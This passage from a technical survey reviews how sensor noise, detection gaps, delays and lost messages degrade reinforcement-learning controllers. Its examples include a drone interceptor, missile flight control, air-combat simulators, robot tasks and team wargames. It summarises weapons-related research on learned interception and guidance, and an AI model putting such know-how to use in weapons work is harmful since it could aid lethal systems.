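The length of the gaps matters as well as the share of readings lost. If each reading has an independent 20% chance of going missing, the chance of losing ten particular readings in a row is about one in ten million. If the same 20% goes missing in long blocks, gaps of ten or more will be common. Van Hamersveld and colleagues at first trained mainly with independent noise and single-frame dropouts, but the filter easily compensated for both. They then grouped the dropouts into longer gaps, which made reliable estimates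 harder and led the policy to fly more cautiously.

Some sensor errors depend on the vehicle's own movement. A radome, the protective nose cone over a missile's radar, bends (refracts) incoming signals, so the target appears slightly out of place. The displacement changes as the missile turns, so steering to correct the error also alters it. *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (2026) compares three flight control systems, one of them learned, in 5,000 simulations for each condition. Without refraction, aerodynamic uncertainty or evasion by the target, the three performed almost identically, so tests under those conditions alone could not have shown which was best. Even slight refraction separated them, and the differences grew as refraction increased.

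### How small errors compound

A wrong sensor reading can lead to a wrong action, which puts the aircraft in a position that a policy with accurate information would not have reached. If such positions were rare in training, the policy's next action is also likely to be poor. A neural network produces an output for any input, but training only improves its outputs for inputs like those it saw in training.

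A bad sensor reading could do much more harm if the policy cannot recover from the mistake it causes. Suppose a policy makes 96 decisions, the maximum in BVR Gym's one-on-one scenario, and each has a 1% chance of going wrong because of a bad reading. If the policy recovers immediately after each mistake, it makes about one wrong decision per engagement on average. If the first mistake takes it permanently outside the situations it trained on, and every later decision is also wrong, the average is about 35.

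A policy acting on noisy sensor data can recover from mistakes, because each new reading gives it a chance to correct the last one. Training from varied starting positions gives it practice in doing so. The danger is greatest when the readings fall outside the range of the training data, because the policy may then be unable to respond correctly to the true situation.

In two flight tests, the interceptor steered away from its target and the testers stopped each attempt. Van Hamersveld and colleagues think the filter had produced estimates of distance and position far beyond those in training. In simulation, starting distances of 150 to 200 metres also made the filter's estimates unstable, and some runs ended in loss of control. An earlier version of the policy received the time since the engagement began as an input. In flight, the software ran continuously while a human switched its control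 of the aircraft on and off, so this number grew far beyond its training range and the aircraft behaved unpredictably.

A network can also be overconfident when its inputs fall outside its training range. *Deep Learning Based Situation Awareness for Multiple Missiles Evasion* (Scukins, Klein and colleagues, 2024) describes an aid that predicts by how much incoming missiles would miss a drone if it escaped in each of eight directions. It was trained on 50,000 simulated engagements per direction, with exact information and missiles launched from 40 to 80 km away. Its predictions were overconfident for missiles launched from further away.

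To allow for sensor errors, the aid draws many possible versions of the launch data, runs each through the networks and measures the spread of the results. An operator might then learn with 90% certainty that the miss distance will exceed 5 km. This is sensible for networks trained on exact data when the errors are small, and the assumed error in launch distance was only 100 metres. It can't correct predictions for launches outside the training range, because nearly all the sampled versions would be outside it too.

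### Adding noise to trained policies

The most direct experiment is to train a policy on clean data, then add errors and measure how much its performance falls. Jamwal and Chebrolu did this in *Learning to Fly* (2026) with a simulated quadrotor that has to keep a target centred in its camera image and at a set distance. Nine of the policy's 12 inputs describe the drone's own motion and attitude. The other three are the target's distance and its horizontal and vertical offsets in the image.

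The study compared two learned policies with two conventional controllers and changed none of them for the noisy tests. One learned policy trained on the full task from the start, and the other trained on gradually harder target positions. Survival is the share of episodes that reached the time limit without a flight failure. The clean rewards below come from the test with stationary targets.

| Controller | Clean reward | Change with visual noise | Change with dropout | Survival with visual noise |
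|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, full task from the start | 89.4 | −27.1% | +1.8% | 97.3% |
| Learned, gradually harder targets | 87.4 | −25.4% | +0.4% | 97.2% |
| Conventional, centring only | 99.4 | −36.6% | +0.5% | 86.7% |
| Conventional, centring and distance | 102.1 | −39.1% | −0.2% | 85.1% |

The learned policies lost a smaller share of their reward, but they also started with less. If the clean rewards in the table also apply to the noise test, all four controllers ended up with rewards of about 62 to 65. The percentages therefore overstate the learned policies' advantage in reward, though their advantage in survival is more convincing.

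The test design also explains much of the contrast between noise and dropout. Jamwal and Chebrolu set both to 0.2, but this doesn't make them equally severe. For noise in the target's position in the image, 0.2 is a standard deviation of one fifth of the image's width or height, about nine times the learned policy's usual centring error. For dropout, it is a 20% chance of losing the visual data at each step, independently of the other steps, so long gaps almost never occur. A drone already pointing at its target loses little by missing one reading. The result doesn't show that the policies could cope with losing sight of a target for several seconds.

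In another test, a 20% error in the camera's focal length changed the reward by at most 1.2%, even though the error is systematic and averaging would not remove it. A wrong focal length scales every offset in the image by the same factor, so a centred target still has an offset of zero. An error that shifted the apparent centre would have made the drone settle in the wrong place.

In *Cooperative Guidance Strategy for Active Defense Spacecraft with Imperfect Information*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2022) also found a fairly modest loss of performance, in a task closer to combat. A spacecraft under attack releases a small defending vehicle to destroy the interceptor, and one policy steers both. After training on exact data, the policy won 99% of noise-free engagements, against 87% for a standard guidance law. When the velocity and acceleration measurements were noisy but the bearing was accurate,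 the policy's win rate fell by less than 25% and stayed above the guidance law's throughout. Noise in the bearing made the policy more sensitive to velocity errors, although increasing the bearing noise further did not make it worse.

Li and colleagues found that a policy trained without noise resisted it better than one guidance law did. This does not fully support their conclusion that training without noise produces a policy with strong resistance to it, and they did not compare theirs with a policy trained on noisy data. The task was also easier in one respect, because the interceptor never disappeared and the policy never had to search for it. The interceptor approached from 300 km at about 15 km a second, so the engagement lasted around 20 seconds.

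*Enhanced method for reinforcement learning based dynamic obstacle avoidance* (2022) tested a learned obstacle-avoidance policy with quite strong noise, and the policy still succeeded in most scenarios. The noise multiplied each input by a random factor with a standard deviation of 0.15. An error of 15% is 15 metres at a distance of 100 metres but only 75 centimetres at 5 metres, so distance readings became more accurate as an obstacle got closer. A constant error of 15 metres would have been a much harder test.

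The largest loss comes from a simulated dogfight. Tasbas, Sahin and Ure (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat*, added random errors to the enemy's position in both training and testing. They trained some agents on the latest observation only and others on the latest two, four or eight. These are the best scores at five of their six noise levels:

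| Noise level | Latest observation only | Latest eight observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107.3 | 104.6 |
| 5 | 90.8 | 98.3 |
| 10 | 68.2 | 88.9 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 70.5 |
| 40 | 19.1 | 45.5 |

When agents received only one observation, the score at the highest noise level was 18% of the score at the lowest. The agents had trained at the same noise levels, so lack of practice with noise can't explain the drop. Part of the loss was probably unavoidable, since no policy can aim precisely at an enemy whose position is uncertain. Another part came from the agents having no memory of earlier observations to average.

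Giving the agent eight observations instead of one helped about as much as halving the noise level. For example, the agent with eight observations scored about the same at level 20 as the agent with one did at level 10. Averaging eight independent errors could in principle reduce the noise further, but the enemy was moving, so the older readings were partly out of date. The simulator drew these errors at random around the true position. Memory would help much less against a bias that lasted for the whole engagement.

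The task also made performance sensitive to noise, because an agent earned positive reward only when it was behind the enemy, within 100 metres, and pointing within 30° of it. At such short distances, a modest error in position produces a large error in angle.

### An interceptor trained with sensor errors

van Hamersveld and colleagues included most of the interceptor's sensor errors in training, and then flew it. They first tried to train a policy directly on the detector's boxes, without the filter, but it never learned to intercept reliably. The final policy received the filter's estimates, and its reward included a bonus for keeping the target near the centre of the image and a penalty for losing it. It therefore had a reason to look after its information.

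Training had ten stages of increasing difficulty, and the policy moved up a stage once it intercepted 75% of its targets. From the first stage to the last, the average gap in detection grew from 0.2 to 0.7 seconds, and the typical error in the box grew from 4% to 12% of its size. Target speed, wind and random variation in the aircraft's properties also increased. The policy did not reach 75% in the ninth stage before training ended.

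The learned policy was compared with two conventional guidance laws that used the same simulated camera and filter. Pure pursuit points the aircraft at the target. Proportional navigation turns it in proportion to how fast the direction to the target is changing. The learned policy did best in most conditions. It intercepted 78% of the targets with the hardest manoeuvres, compared with 62% for pure pursuit and 54% for proportional navigation. All three did worse with longer gaps, though the decline levelled off once the average gap exceeded 1.4 seconds.

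The policy was weaker outside its training conditions. It intercepted 70% of targets flying straight at 20 metres a second, which was partly beyond its training range, while pure pursuit intercepted 92%. Its success rate was 83% when it chased a target from behind but 47% when it approached at 45°, probably because it had trained mainly on chases.

The simulations also indicate how much a better sensor would help. The designers repeated the tests with an ideal camera that had a 180° field of view and detected everything within it. In the final stages, both conventional laws with the ideal camera did about as well as the learned policy with the realistic one. The learned policy improved too, and its performance fell much more slowly from stage to stage. The comparison somewhat favours the learned policy, because missiles that use proportional navigation usually have a sensor that swivels to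 follow the target, while this camera was fixed to the aircraft.

The designers began the real flight tests with virtual targets. The onboard computer calculated where a target at known coordinates would appear in the image and passed a bounding box for it to the filter, so there were no missed detections. The interceptor reached a stationary virtual target in five of six attempts and came within 3 metres of a moving one in four of eight. Against a real drone whose pilot was trying to evade it, the interceptor succeeded in three of six attempts.

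Success rates were equal for moving virtual targets and real ones, but 14 flights are too few, and the measures of success too different, to rule out that the real camera reduced performance. Pilots took over near the real drone to prevent a collision, and its flight log was corrupted. Estimates from video frames put the three successful passes at 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres, although the aircraft probably came closer in at least two of them.

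The policy intercepted real targets even though a programming mistake had made turning about twice as hard in training as in reality. It also succeeded in one flight despite going at least 1.7 seconds without a detection.

The training had included long gaps in detection but no false detections. In the first flight against the real drone, the detector locked on to a bird or another aircraft, which the human operators also mistook for the target. The detections soon stopped, but the filter kept predicting a normal approach, and the interceptor was still flying towards the predicted position 3.7 seconds after the last detection. Training with long gaps had prepared the policy to keep going until a target reappeared, and nothing in its observation showed whether the target was hidden or had never been there.

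## Delayed information

The interceptor flew on for 3.7 seconds after its last detection, acting on old data because no newer data existed. Delay causes a similar problem even when every sensor works, because either newer data have not yet reached the policy or the action it chose has not yet taken effect.

### Observation, computation and action delay

*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2026) divides delay into three parts. Observation delay is the time needed to collect sensor data and send them to the agent. Computation delay is the time the agent needs to choose an action. Action delay is the time before that action takes effect, which includes sending the command and waiting for machinery to respond. If these delays are 0.3, 0.05 and 0.15 seconds, each action takes effect half a second after the situation it responds to.

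According to Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*, only the total delay matters for choosing an action, so designers can treat all of it as observation delay. The parts of the delay still differ in what the agent can know about them. A time stamp shows how old an observation is, but when the agent sends a command, it can't yet know how long the command will take to arrive.

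A delay can also be fixed or random. Observations with a fixed delay arrive in order and are always equally old, but when the delay is random, several may arrive at once, none may arrive, or an older one may arrive after a newer one. Wikman and colleagues measured delays over a university library's WiFi network at lunchtime by sending 100,000 packets, one every 8 milliseconds. The median round trip took one 8-millisecond step and the average took 2.8 steps. About one packet in a hundred took 16 steps or longer, and the slowest took 49, or nearly 0.4 seconds. The long delays came in clusters, so the latest delay helped predict the next one.

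### How far a target moves during the delay

Suppose an aircraft and its target have a closing speed of 600 metres a second. If the data are half a second old and the agent does not correct for the delay, the target appears 300 metres farther away than it is.

The agent can remove this error by extrapolation, which means moving the target along its last known velocity for the length of the delay. But extrapolation assumes that the target has kept flying straight. If the target began a 9 g turn just after the measurement, it has been accelerating sideways at about 88 metres per second squared. After a delay $\tau$, its distance from the extrapolated position is roughly

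$$\tfrac{1}{2} a \tau^2$$

where $a$ is the acceleration.

| Delay | Error without correction | Error after extrapolation, if the target turns at 9 g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 60 m | 0.4 m |
| 0.5 s | 300 m | 11 m |
| 1 s | 600 m | 44 m |
| 3 s | 1,800 m | about 400 m |

The remaining error grows with the square of the delay, so halving the delay cuts the error to a quarter. Its effect depends on the distance to the target. Under the AlphaDogfight rules, an error of 11 metres exceeds the radius of the firing cone at any distance below about 2,000 feet. An error of 400 metres at a distance of 40 km changes the direction to the target by only about half a degree.

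Extrapolation also requires the target's velocity and the age of the data to be accurate. An error of 10 metres a second in the velocity adds 30 metres of position error over three seconds. At this closing speed, an error of a tenth of a second in the age leaves a position error of 60 metres.

### Why the latest observation is not enough

From the agent's point of view, delay breaks the Markov property, which is the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Suppose the latest observation is five steps old and shows an aircraft flying straight. Since then, the agent could have ordered five left turns or five right turns. The observation is the same in both cases, but the aircraft's present position differs, so the best next action may differ too.

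The standard repair is to add the missing actions to the state. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) sets this out formally for a fixed delay of $\Delta$ steps. The extended state is the last known state plus every action taken since:

$$x_t = (s_{t-\Delta},\, a_{t-\Delta},\, a_{t-\Delta+1},\, \ldots,\, a_{t-1})$$

Adding the actions taken during the delay to the state restores the Markov property, and the best policy for this extended problem is also the best for the delayed one. But the number of states grows exponentially with the delay. With nine actions and five steps of delay, it grows by a factor of $9^5 = 59{,}049$. In BVR Sim, a two-second delay spans five decisions, so the 15 possible heading changes alone would multiply the number of states by $15^5 = 759{,}375$.

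These figures overstate the difficulty for a neural network, because it does not store a separate entry for each state and its input grows by only five actions. It still has to learn how those actions combine. According to a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a larger input can slow learning and reduce performance. An early experiment, *At Human Speed* (2018), gave agents the current state and their pending actions in six Atari games. As the action delay rose from zero to a third of a second, scores fell significantly in five of the games, and the results for Ms. Pac-Man were mixed.

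The extended state doesn't reveal the present state, but it does determine a belief about it. If $T$ is the transition function, the belief is

$$b(s_t \mid x_t) = \sum_{s_{t-\Delta+1},\ldots,s_{t-1}} \; \prod_{i=t-\Delta}^{t-1} T(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i)$$

The formula adds up the probabilities of all the paths that could lead from the last known state to the present one. If chance plays no part, only one path is possible and the agent can work out the present state exactly. In a fight, however, the list contains only the agent's own actions. The opponent has also been acting during the delay, and the agent can only estimate how. It may miss a maneuver such as the 9 g turn.

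### What delay costs in a simulator

Wikman and colleagues point out that delay should therefore not reduce an ideal agent's reward in a simulator without randomness. They contrast this with an environment that flips a coin at every step and gives the agent a reward of 1 for naming the face that is showing. Without delay, the agent always earns 1. With a delay of one step, it has to guess the next flip and earns 0.5 on average, however much it is trained.

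They tested the effect in HalfCheetah, a standard task in which a simulated two-legged robot earns reward for running fast. To make the simulator less predictable, they added random noise to the robot's actions but not to its observations. At the 20% setting, the noise has a standard deviation of one fifth of each action's full range, so the robot's movements often differ considerably from those the policy commands. Each step lasts 0.05 seconds, so the delays in the table run from 0.15 to 1.2 seconds.

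| Action noise | 3 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps | 18 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,160 | 6,030 | 5,960 | 5,730 | 3,900 |
| 5% | 7,120 | 5,400 | 5,200 | 4,990 | 4,520 |
| 10% | 6,460 | 4,380 | 4,000 | 2,610 | 3,640 |
| 20% | 4,930 | 3,190 | 1,880 | 2,040 | 1,300 |

Each score in the table comes from a separate policy, which the researchers trained for that combination of delay and noise using an existing method called BPQL. In BPQL, the policy receives the extended state, while the critic evaluates the actual state once the delay has passed. The table therefore shows how much delay lowers the score of a policy trained with exactly that delay. A policy trained without delay would presumably do worse under the same delay.

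The top row also separates the two kinds of loss. Without noise, the best possible score is the same at every delay, so the whole fall from 8,160 to 3,900 comes from the difficulty of learning. With noise, part of the fall is unavoidable because no policy can predict the robot's present state exactly. At a delay of 21 steps, the policy without noise scored 71% of its score at a delay of three steps, while the policy with 20% noise scored 36%.

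Individual figures are less reliable than the general pattern because each comes from a single trained policy. At a delay of 24 steps, for example, the policy with 5% noise did better than the one with none. Performance can also drop sharply when the delay increases slightly. In Humanoid, a similar task with a human-shaped robot, policies trained with 2.5% noise scored 5,457 at a delay of 15 steps and 1,692 at 18. Without noise, the score fell only from 5,384 to 5,207 over the same range.

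In an engagement, the opponent probably adds more unpredictability than random noise does. Delay could therefore look almost harmless in a simulator where the opponent is passive or fully predictable.

### Reacting and predicting

Delay also affects which tactics are worth learning. In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) trained agents by self-play in a simple fighting game in which two characters move, block and attack. The designer can set the delay, in frames, between choosing an action and carrying it out. The default is eight frames, or about 0.13 seconds at 60 frames a second.

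With no delay, each agent could respond to an attack on the same frame it began, and the agents used what McDonald and colleagues call degenerate, purely reactive strategies. With a longer delay, more attacks were too fast to react to, so the agents had to predict their opponent's intentions. At very long delays, play became almost random.

This resembles the defender who never learned to scout. An agent that can always react in time has no reason to predict its opponent or to choose a position that is safe against several possible attacks. If it must then act on data that are half a second old, correcting the target's position will not give it those skills. However, the fighting game is far simpler than air combat, where the delay at which reacting stops working will depend on the speed of the aircraft and weapons.

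### Prediction, memory and waiting

An agent can use the extended state to predict the present state and then act as if the prediction were true, instead of learning from the extended state directly. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) trained a model to predict one step ahead and applied it once for each step of delay. Because neither the model nor the policy depended on a particular delay, an agent trained with a delay of 10 steps could also run with delays of 5 to 15 steps, and it did better when the delay was shorter. In the same study, a network with memory but no information about the delay gave no improvement.

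A small error in each predicted step can grow over a long delay. Lee and colleagues tested a method of this type with random delays of up to 20 steps. On a simple balancing task, whose state has four numbers, it scored 934, compared with 964 for an agent without delay. On Humanoid, whose state has 376 numbers, it scored 370, while the agent without delay scored 3,228. They suggest that accumulated prediction errors explain such failures.

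Another option is to give the policy memory, most simply by showing it its last few observations. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (Karamzade, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a filter that tracks when each observation was made. If an old observation arrives late, the filter goes back to that moment, adds the observation and recalculates everything since. When observations are incomplete, the agent should not discard one just because it is old. For example, a late radar reading may contain an aircraft that all the newer readings missed.

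In Humanoid, with delays of up to ten steps, the filter scored 1,854, while simply stacking observations scored 522. But stacking did better in Hopper, a simpler task with a one-legged robot, especially at longer delays. The filter's advantage was clearer when the delays in testing differed from those in training. After training on delays of 0 to 20 steps, the filter did much better when delays were shorter and lost little when they were longer, while stacking hardly improved with shorter delays and got much worse with longer ones.

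Karamzade and colleagues also tested two common shortcuts on simulated robot arms that had 50 steps to finish a task. One was to pause until new data arrived. With delays of up to five steps, this succeeded every time at closing a drawer but almost never at the other three tasks. An aircraft is even less able to pause because it keeps moving. The other shortcut was to treat the latest observation as current. This worked well on three of the four tasks at short delays, but at delays of about 20 steps it succeeded in only 12% of attempts to press a button, compared with 91% for the filter.

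In one experiment, they trained an agent without any delay and added the filter only when they tested it with delays of up to ten steps. It did worse than agents trained under delay in three of six tasks, about the same in two and better in one. In HalfCheetah it scored 2,642, compared with 4,985 for agents trained under delay, but in Humanoid the scores were 1,809 and 1,854. A good estimate of the present can therefore recover much of the performance lost to delay without retraining, at least in tasks with no opponent. Mednikov and Gal (2026), in *Decoupled Delay Compensation*, apply the same idea to agents whose messages to each other arrive late.

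### Adapting to a random delay

A designer can turn a random delay into a fixed one by holding every observation until the maximum possible delay has passed since it was made. Lee and colleagues call the result a conservative agent. This approach allows the use of methods designed for fixed delays. The agent did about as well under random delays as the same method did under a fixed delay of the maximum length. In HalfCheetah, it scored 5,584 when the maximum delay was five steps and 3,727 when it was 20, compared with 8,608 for an agent without delay.

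An ordinary agent that ignored the delay did no better than random actions in HalfCheetah, even when the delay never exceeded five steps. That result somewhat exaggerates the harm from delay, because the agent also did nothing whenever it had no new usable observation. When Wikman and colleagues let an ordinary agent act on delayed observations as they arrived, it scored 3,325 in HalfCheetah with the delays from the library. The delays also differed between the two experiments, so comparing the scores does not show how much of the harm came from doing nothing.

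The conservative method wastes information when most delays are short. In the library, the median delay was one step, but an agent that allowed for a 16-step delay would always act on data 16 steps old. Wikman and colleagues developed a way to take advantage of shorter delays without knowing them in advance. The agent sends a table of possible actions instead of a single action. Each row is for a different arrival time, and software on the vehicle picks the row that matches the actual delay. The vehicle then uses the later entries in that row until the next table arrives.

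To fill in a row, the agent must estimate what the vehicle will have done by the time the row applies, which depends on when the agent's earlier tables arrive. The agent assumes that those tables have the same delay as the row. A learned model then predicts the range of states the vehicle might be in, and the policy chooses an action for that range. The assumption is reasonable when long delays come in clusters, but it fails when the delay changes suddenly.

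The study compared this method, called ACDA, with six alternatives on five robot tasks with 5% action noise. Two of the alternatives were versions of SAC, a standard learning algorithm. One ignored the delay, and the other treated it as fixed at its assumed maximum. BPQL and VDPO also used that maximum, and VDPO learns by imitating an expert that has no delay. DCAC is designed for random delays, and Dreamer learns a model of its environment. The delays came from three simulated processes and two sets of WiFi measurements.

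With the library delays, ACDA scored 8,369 in HalfCheetah, about twice as much as VDPO, the next best. In Humanoid it scored 5,606, and Dreamer came second with 2,867. ACDA did best in 24 of the 25 combinations of task and delay. However, the comparison put the fixed-delay methods at a disadvantage because they had to assume a delay close to the worst case. When the researchers also tried them with shorter assumed delays, which the real delay sometimes exceeded, ACDA was best in 15 of the 25. Much of its advantage therefore came from not having to choose one delay in advance.

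The library test also imposed longer delays than the network itself, because the researchers replayed the delays as numbers of steps, and a step in HalfCheetah lasts 50 milliseconds instead of 8. A 16-step delay lasted about 0.13 seconds in the library but 0.8 seconds in the simulation.

### Delay in physical machines

Two earlier studies with real machines showed why the simulator itself needs a delay. *Cloud-Edge Training Architecture for Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Theile and colleagues, 2022) trained an agent to swing up a pendulum on a moving cart and balance it. The agent trained first in a simulator and then on the physical pendulum. Its observation included its last five actions, because the researchers expected delays on the physical system. But the first simulator had no delay, so the action history was useless there and the agent learned to ignore it. Adding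 a delay of one step to the simulator made the history useful.

They also note that an action history restores the Markov property only if the delay is consistent or predictable. On the real machine, they kept the delay consistent by giving computation and communication fixed time slots. The policy ran on a small computer beside the pendulum, while a more powerful one elsewhere did the training, so slow training steps could not delay the controls.

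*Sim-to-real transfer of active suspension control using deep reinforcement learning* (Wiberg, Wallin and colleagues, 2023) studies a six-wheeled forestry vehicle that weighs 31 tonnes fully loaded. Its hydraulics respond slowly. The throttle took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds to act on a command, the steering 0.2 to 0.5 seconds and the suspension 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. The team trained some policies under ideal conditions and others with sensor noise, random delays within these ranges and a memory of eight observations.

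In simulation, delay had the largest effect on policies trained without it, while noise had only a minor effect on any of the policies. But the delay was a much larger disturbance than the noise. The noise in the vehicle's position had a standard deviation of 5 millimetres, whereas the vehicle travels 56 centimetres during a 0.7-second delay at 0.8 metres a second, the speed limit set by the reward. The simulated readings of the load on each wheel were also already noisy, so even the policies trained under ideal conditions had been exposed to some noise. For this reason, Wiberg and colleagues describe the effect of adding noise as unclear.

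On the real vehicle, the two policies trained with delay and noise reached the target in three of three and two of three attempts on level ground. A policy trained under ideal conditions, with the same penalty for abrupt changes of control, reached it in one of three. The attempts were few, and they don't separate the effect of delay from that of noise. Another policy, trained under ideal conditions without the penalty, did best in simulation, even when the researchers added delay and noise to the test. Its performance dropped sharply on the real vehicle, so choosing a policy by the simulated test would have meant choosing the wrong one. The policy switched the controls rapidly between extremes, which the real hydraulics, unlike the simulated ones, did not tolerate.

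More recent drone studies measure the delay and build it into the simulator. *E2E-Fly* (2026) reports that unmodelled delay can make a quadrotor oscillate or lose control. The researchers recorded how the real aircraft responded to commands and adjusted the simulator until the difference in delay was negligible. The simulated and real aircraft then behaved almost identically. *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026) uses measurements from the aircraft to model the delays of the actuators, sensors and state estimator separately.

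*Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) trains with a delay of 30 to 40 milliseconds, drawn at random for each flight and then held constant. This is sensible when the camera, computer and motors are all on the same small aircraft. It would not prepare a policy for a radio link like the library network, where the delay could jump from one step to more than 16 during an engagement.

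## Late, lost and false messages within a team

An aircraft can track a target on its own radar, but it learns mostly by radio what a teammate has detected or which target the teammate has chosen. Those messages can arrive late or not at all, and they can come from a teammate that is damaged or under enemy control.

### How team policies are trained

*Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-agent cooperative teaming strategies* (2026) describes the main ways to train and control a team of agents. In fully decentralised learning, each agent learns by itself and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Because the teammates are also learning, the environment keeps changing, which makes a good policy harder to find. At the other extreme, one joint policy controls all the agents, and they share everything they know during training and use.

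The usual compromise between these extremes is central training with separate execution. Each agent's policy acts on its own observations but is trained with a critic that receives the full state and every agent's action. In a team, the critic also has to estimate how much each agent contributed to the shared reward.

Losing messages changes the policies' inputs, whereas removing the critic after training does not. In designs with communication, agent $i$ chooses its action with a policy $\pi^i(a^i \mid o^i, M^i)$, where $o^i$ is its own observation and $M^i$ is the set of messages it has received. Gao, Liang and colleagues point out in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays* (2026) that most such methods assume messages arrive in the same step they are sent. Under that assumption, $M^i$ is always complete and current during training, so the policy is never trained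 on missing or late messages.

### Range limits and lost messages

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) shows how strongly a team can come to depend on its messages. The researchers trained one team with every message arriving and others with a random 20%, 50% or 80% of messages missing. They then tested the teams with two kinds of loss. In one, messages got through only between agents within a certain range. In the other, links switched between good and bad states, so losses came in bursts. These are the average scores in a simulated chase:

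| Test condition | Trained with all messages | Trained with 20% missing |
|---|---|---|
| All messages arrive | 75.9 | 70.3 |
| Bursts of loss, heaviest setting | 54.4 | 69.8 |
| Longest range limit | 19.5 | 69.0 |
| Middle range limit | 10.9 | 70.1 |
| Shortest range limit | 1.5 | 68.7 |

The range limits did far more damage than the bursts. The researchers suggest that the bursts had little effect because they were too mild or the 25-step episodes were too short. A range limit also cuts off the same teammates for as long as they stay out of range.

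The scores in the last column stay steady even when nearly all messages disappear, so that team can't have been getting much from them. The chase apparently doesn't require messages, and the first team depended on them only because they had always arrived in training. A team trained without any messages scored 71.2 at the shortest range, which supports this reading. However, the same team scored only 5.2 with perfect links, which is hard to explain unless the test gave it messages that it had never learned to use. In most cases, the standard deviations were also almost as large as the average scores.

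How much message loss to include in training depends on the task. In a task with an adversary, the score of the team trained with 20% message loss fell from −6.8 with perfect links to −27.3 at the shortest range, while the score of the team trained with 80% loss stayed at about −6.7. But in another task, training with 80% loss lowered the score with perfect links from 51.0 to 38.0.

The study's own method rewards agents for letting intact messages influence their actions and penalises them for being influenced by damaged ones. Teams trained this way scored 134.7 in the chase with perfect links and 138.0 at the shortest range. They already did far better than the other teams when no messages were lost, so much of their advantage has little to do with robustness. Matching the message losses in training to those in the test helped further, raising the score in one task at the shortest range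 from 62.1 to 80.2.

### Messages that arrive late

Gao and colleagues tested teams whose messages took one to five steps to arrive. The delay varied by message and by pair of agents, and agents using their own method, CDCMA, did not know how old a message was. Two of the tests used StarCraft II, a video game often used to test team policies. In both, an unarmed scout finds the enemy, and the armed units depend on it to learn where to go. The table shows the percentage of games won as long delays became more common. TGCNet is designed for prompt messages and CoDe for late ones.

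| Method and armed units | Easy | Medium | Hard | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDCMA, two units | 87.5 | 75.0 | 68.8 | 63.3 |
| TGCNet, two units | 63.3 | 56.3 | 50.8 | 49.2 |
| CoDe, two units | 58.6 | 40.6 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| CDCMA, ten units | 92.2 | 86.7 | 83.6 | 73.4 |
| TGCNet, ten units | 66.4 | 43.0 | 54.7 | 44.5 |
| CoDe, ten units | 32.8 | 35.2 | 24.2 | 25.0 |

CDCMA compares a late message with two alternatives, receiving no message and receiving a current one. It gives each possible sender a score

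$$c = G - \lambda D$$

where $G$ is the expected gain over having no message and $D$ measures how much the receiver's choice of action would differ if the message were current. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two. Gao and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the reward lost to delay, which depends on these differences in action. A late message that leads to the same choice as a current one therefore costs nothing.

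Each agent requests messages only from teammates with a positive predicted score. The sender adds a forecast of what it will observe over the next few steps, so that the message is still useful when it arrives. In a navigation task, removing this forecast hurt performance more than removing any other part of the method. In a separate pursuit task, forecasts worked best when they reached as far ahead as the longest delay, because prediction errors outweighed the benefit of forecasting further.

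Training with long delays also helped only slightly in the navigation task. CDCMA scored −1.70 when it trained and ran with the easy delays. With the very hard delays, that same policy scored −1.93, and a policy trained on those delays scored −1.89. Most of the small loss therefore came from the older information itself. All these tests assumed that every message eventually arrived and that requests took no time, so they don't cover a link that both delays and loses messages.

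### Pictures of different ages

In a team, a difference in delay between teammates can do more harm than the delay itself. Suppose aircraft A and B are at opposite ends of a 10 km line, targets X and Y are flying along it, and each aircraft attacks the target nearer to it. If both aircraft have the same picture, they always choose different targets without negotiating.

Two seconds ago, target X was 4.8 km from A and target Y was 5.2 km from A. The targets have since passed each other, each flying at 200 metres a second, so X is now 5.2 km from A and Y is 4.8 km from A. A may see this on its own radar while B still relies on a track that is two seconds old.

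| A's picture | B's picture | A attacks | B attacks | Targets covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Current | Y | X | 2 |
| 2 seconds old | 2 seconds old | X | Y | 2 |
| Current | 2 seconds old | Y | Y | 1 |
| 2 seconds old | Current | X | X | 1 |

If both pictures are old, each aircraft flies about 400 metres further than necessary, but the team still covers both targets. If only A's picture is current, both aircraft attack Y and nobody attacks X. Giving one aircraft better information has made the team's result worse. This can't happen to a single agent that makes the best use of its information.

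The team could avoid the mistake if both aircraft used the older picture, much as a conservative agent holds every observation until the maximum delay has passed. But A would have to ignore good data, and it would need to know which picture B had, which it can't be certain of if B's acknowledgement can also be lost. The fault is easy to overlook in testing because it appears only when the targets cross during the delay.

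### Message priorities in a wargame

Balasoiu, Honhaga and colleagues (2025), in *SWAR*, measured how messages affect battle losses. SWAR, the SMARTNet Wargame for AI Research, is a simulator that researchers in Adelaide developed with Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Each side has a headquarters and six mobile units. Blue's headquarters uses its units' reports to order attacks and retreats, while Red's units do not communicate. In the limited setting, each agent can send one message every two steps. The last column is calculated from the two columns of losses.

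| Blue's messages | Blue losses | Red losses | Red losses per Blue loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 58.3% | 1.00 |
| Limited, no priorities | 76.4% | 69.7% | 0.91 |
| Limited, enemy positions first | 60.6% | 54.0% | 0.89 |
| Unlimited | 44.9% | 85.3% | 1.90 |

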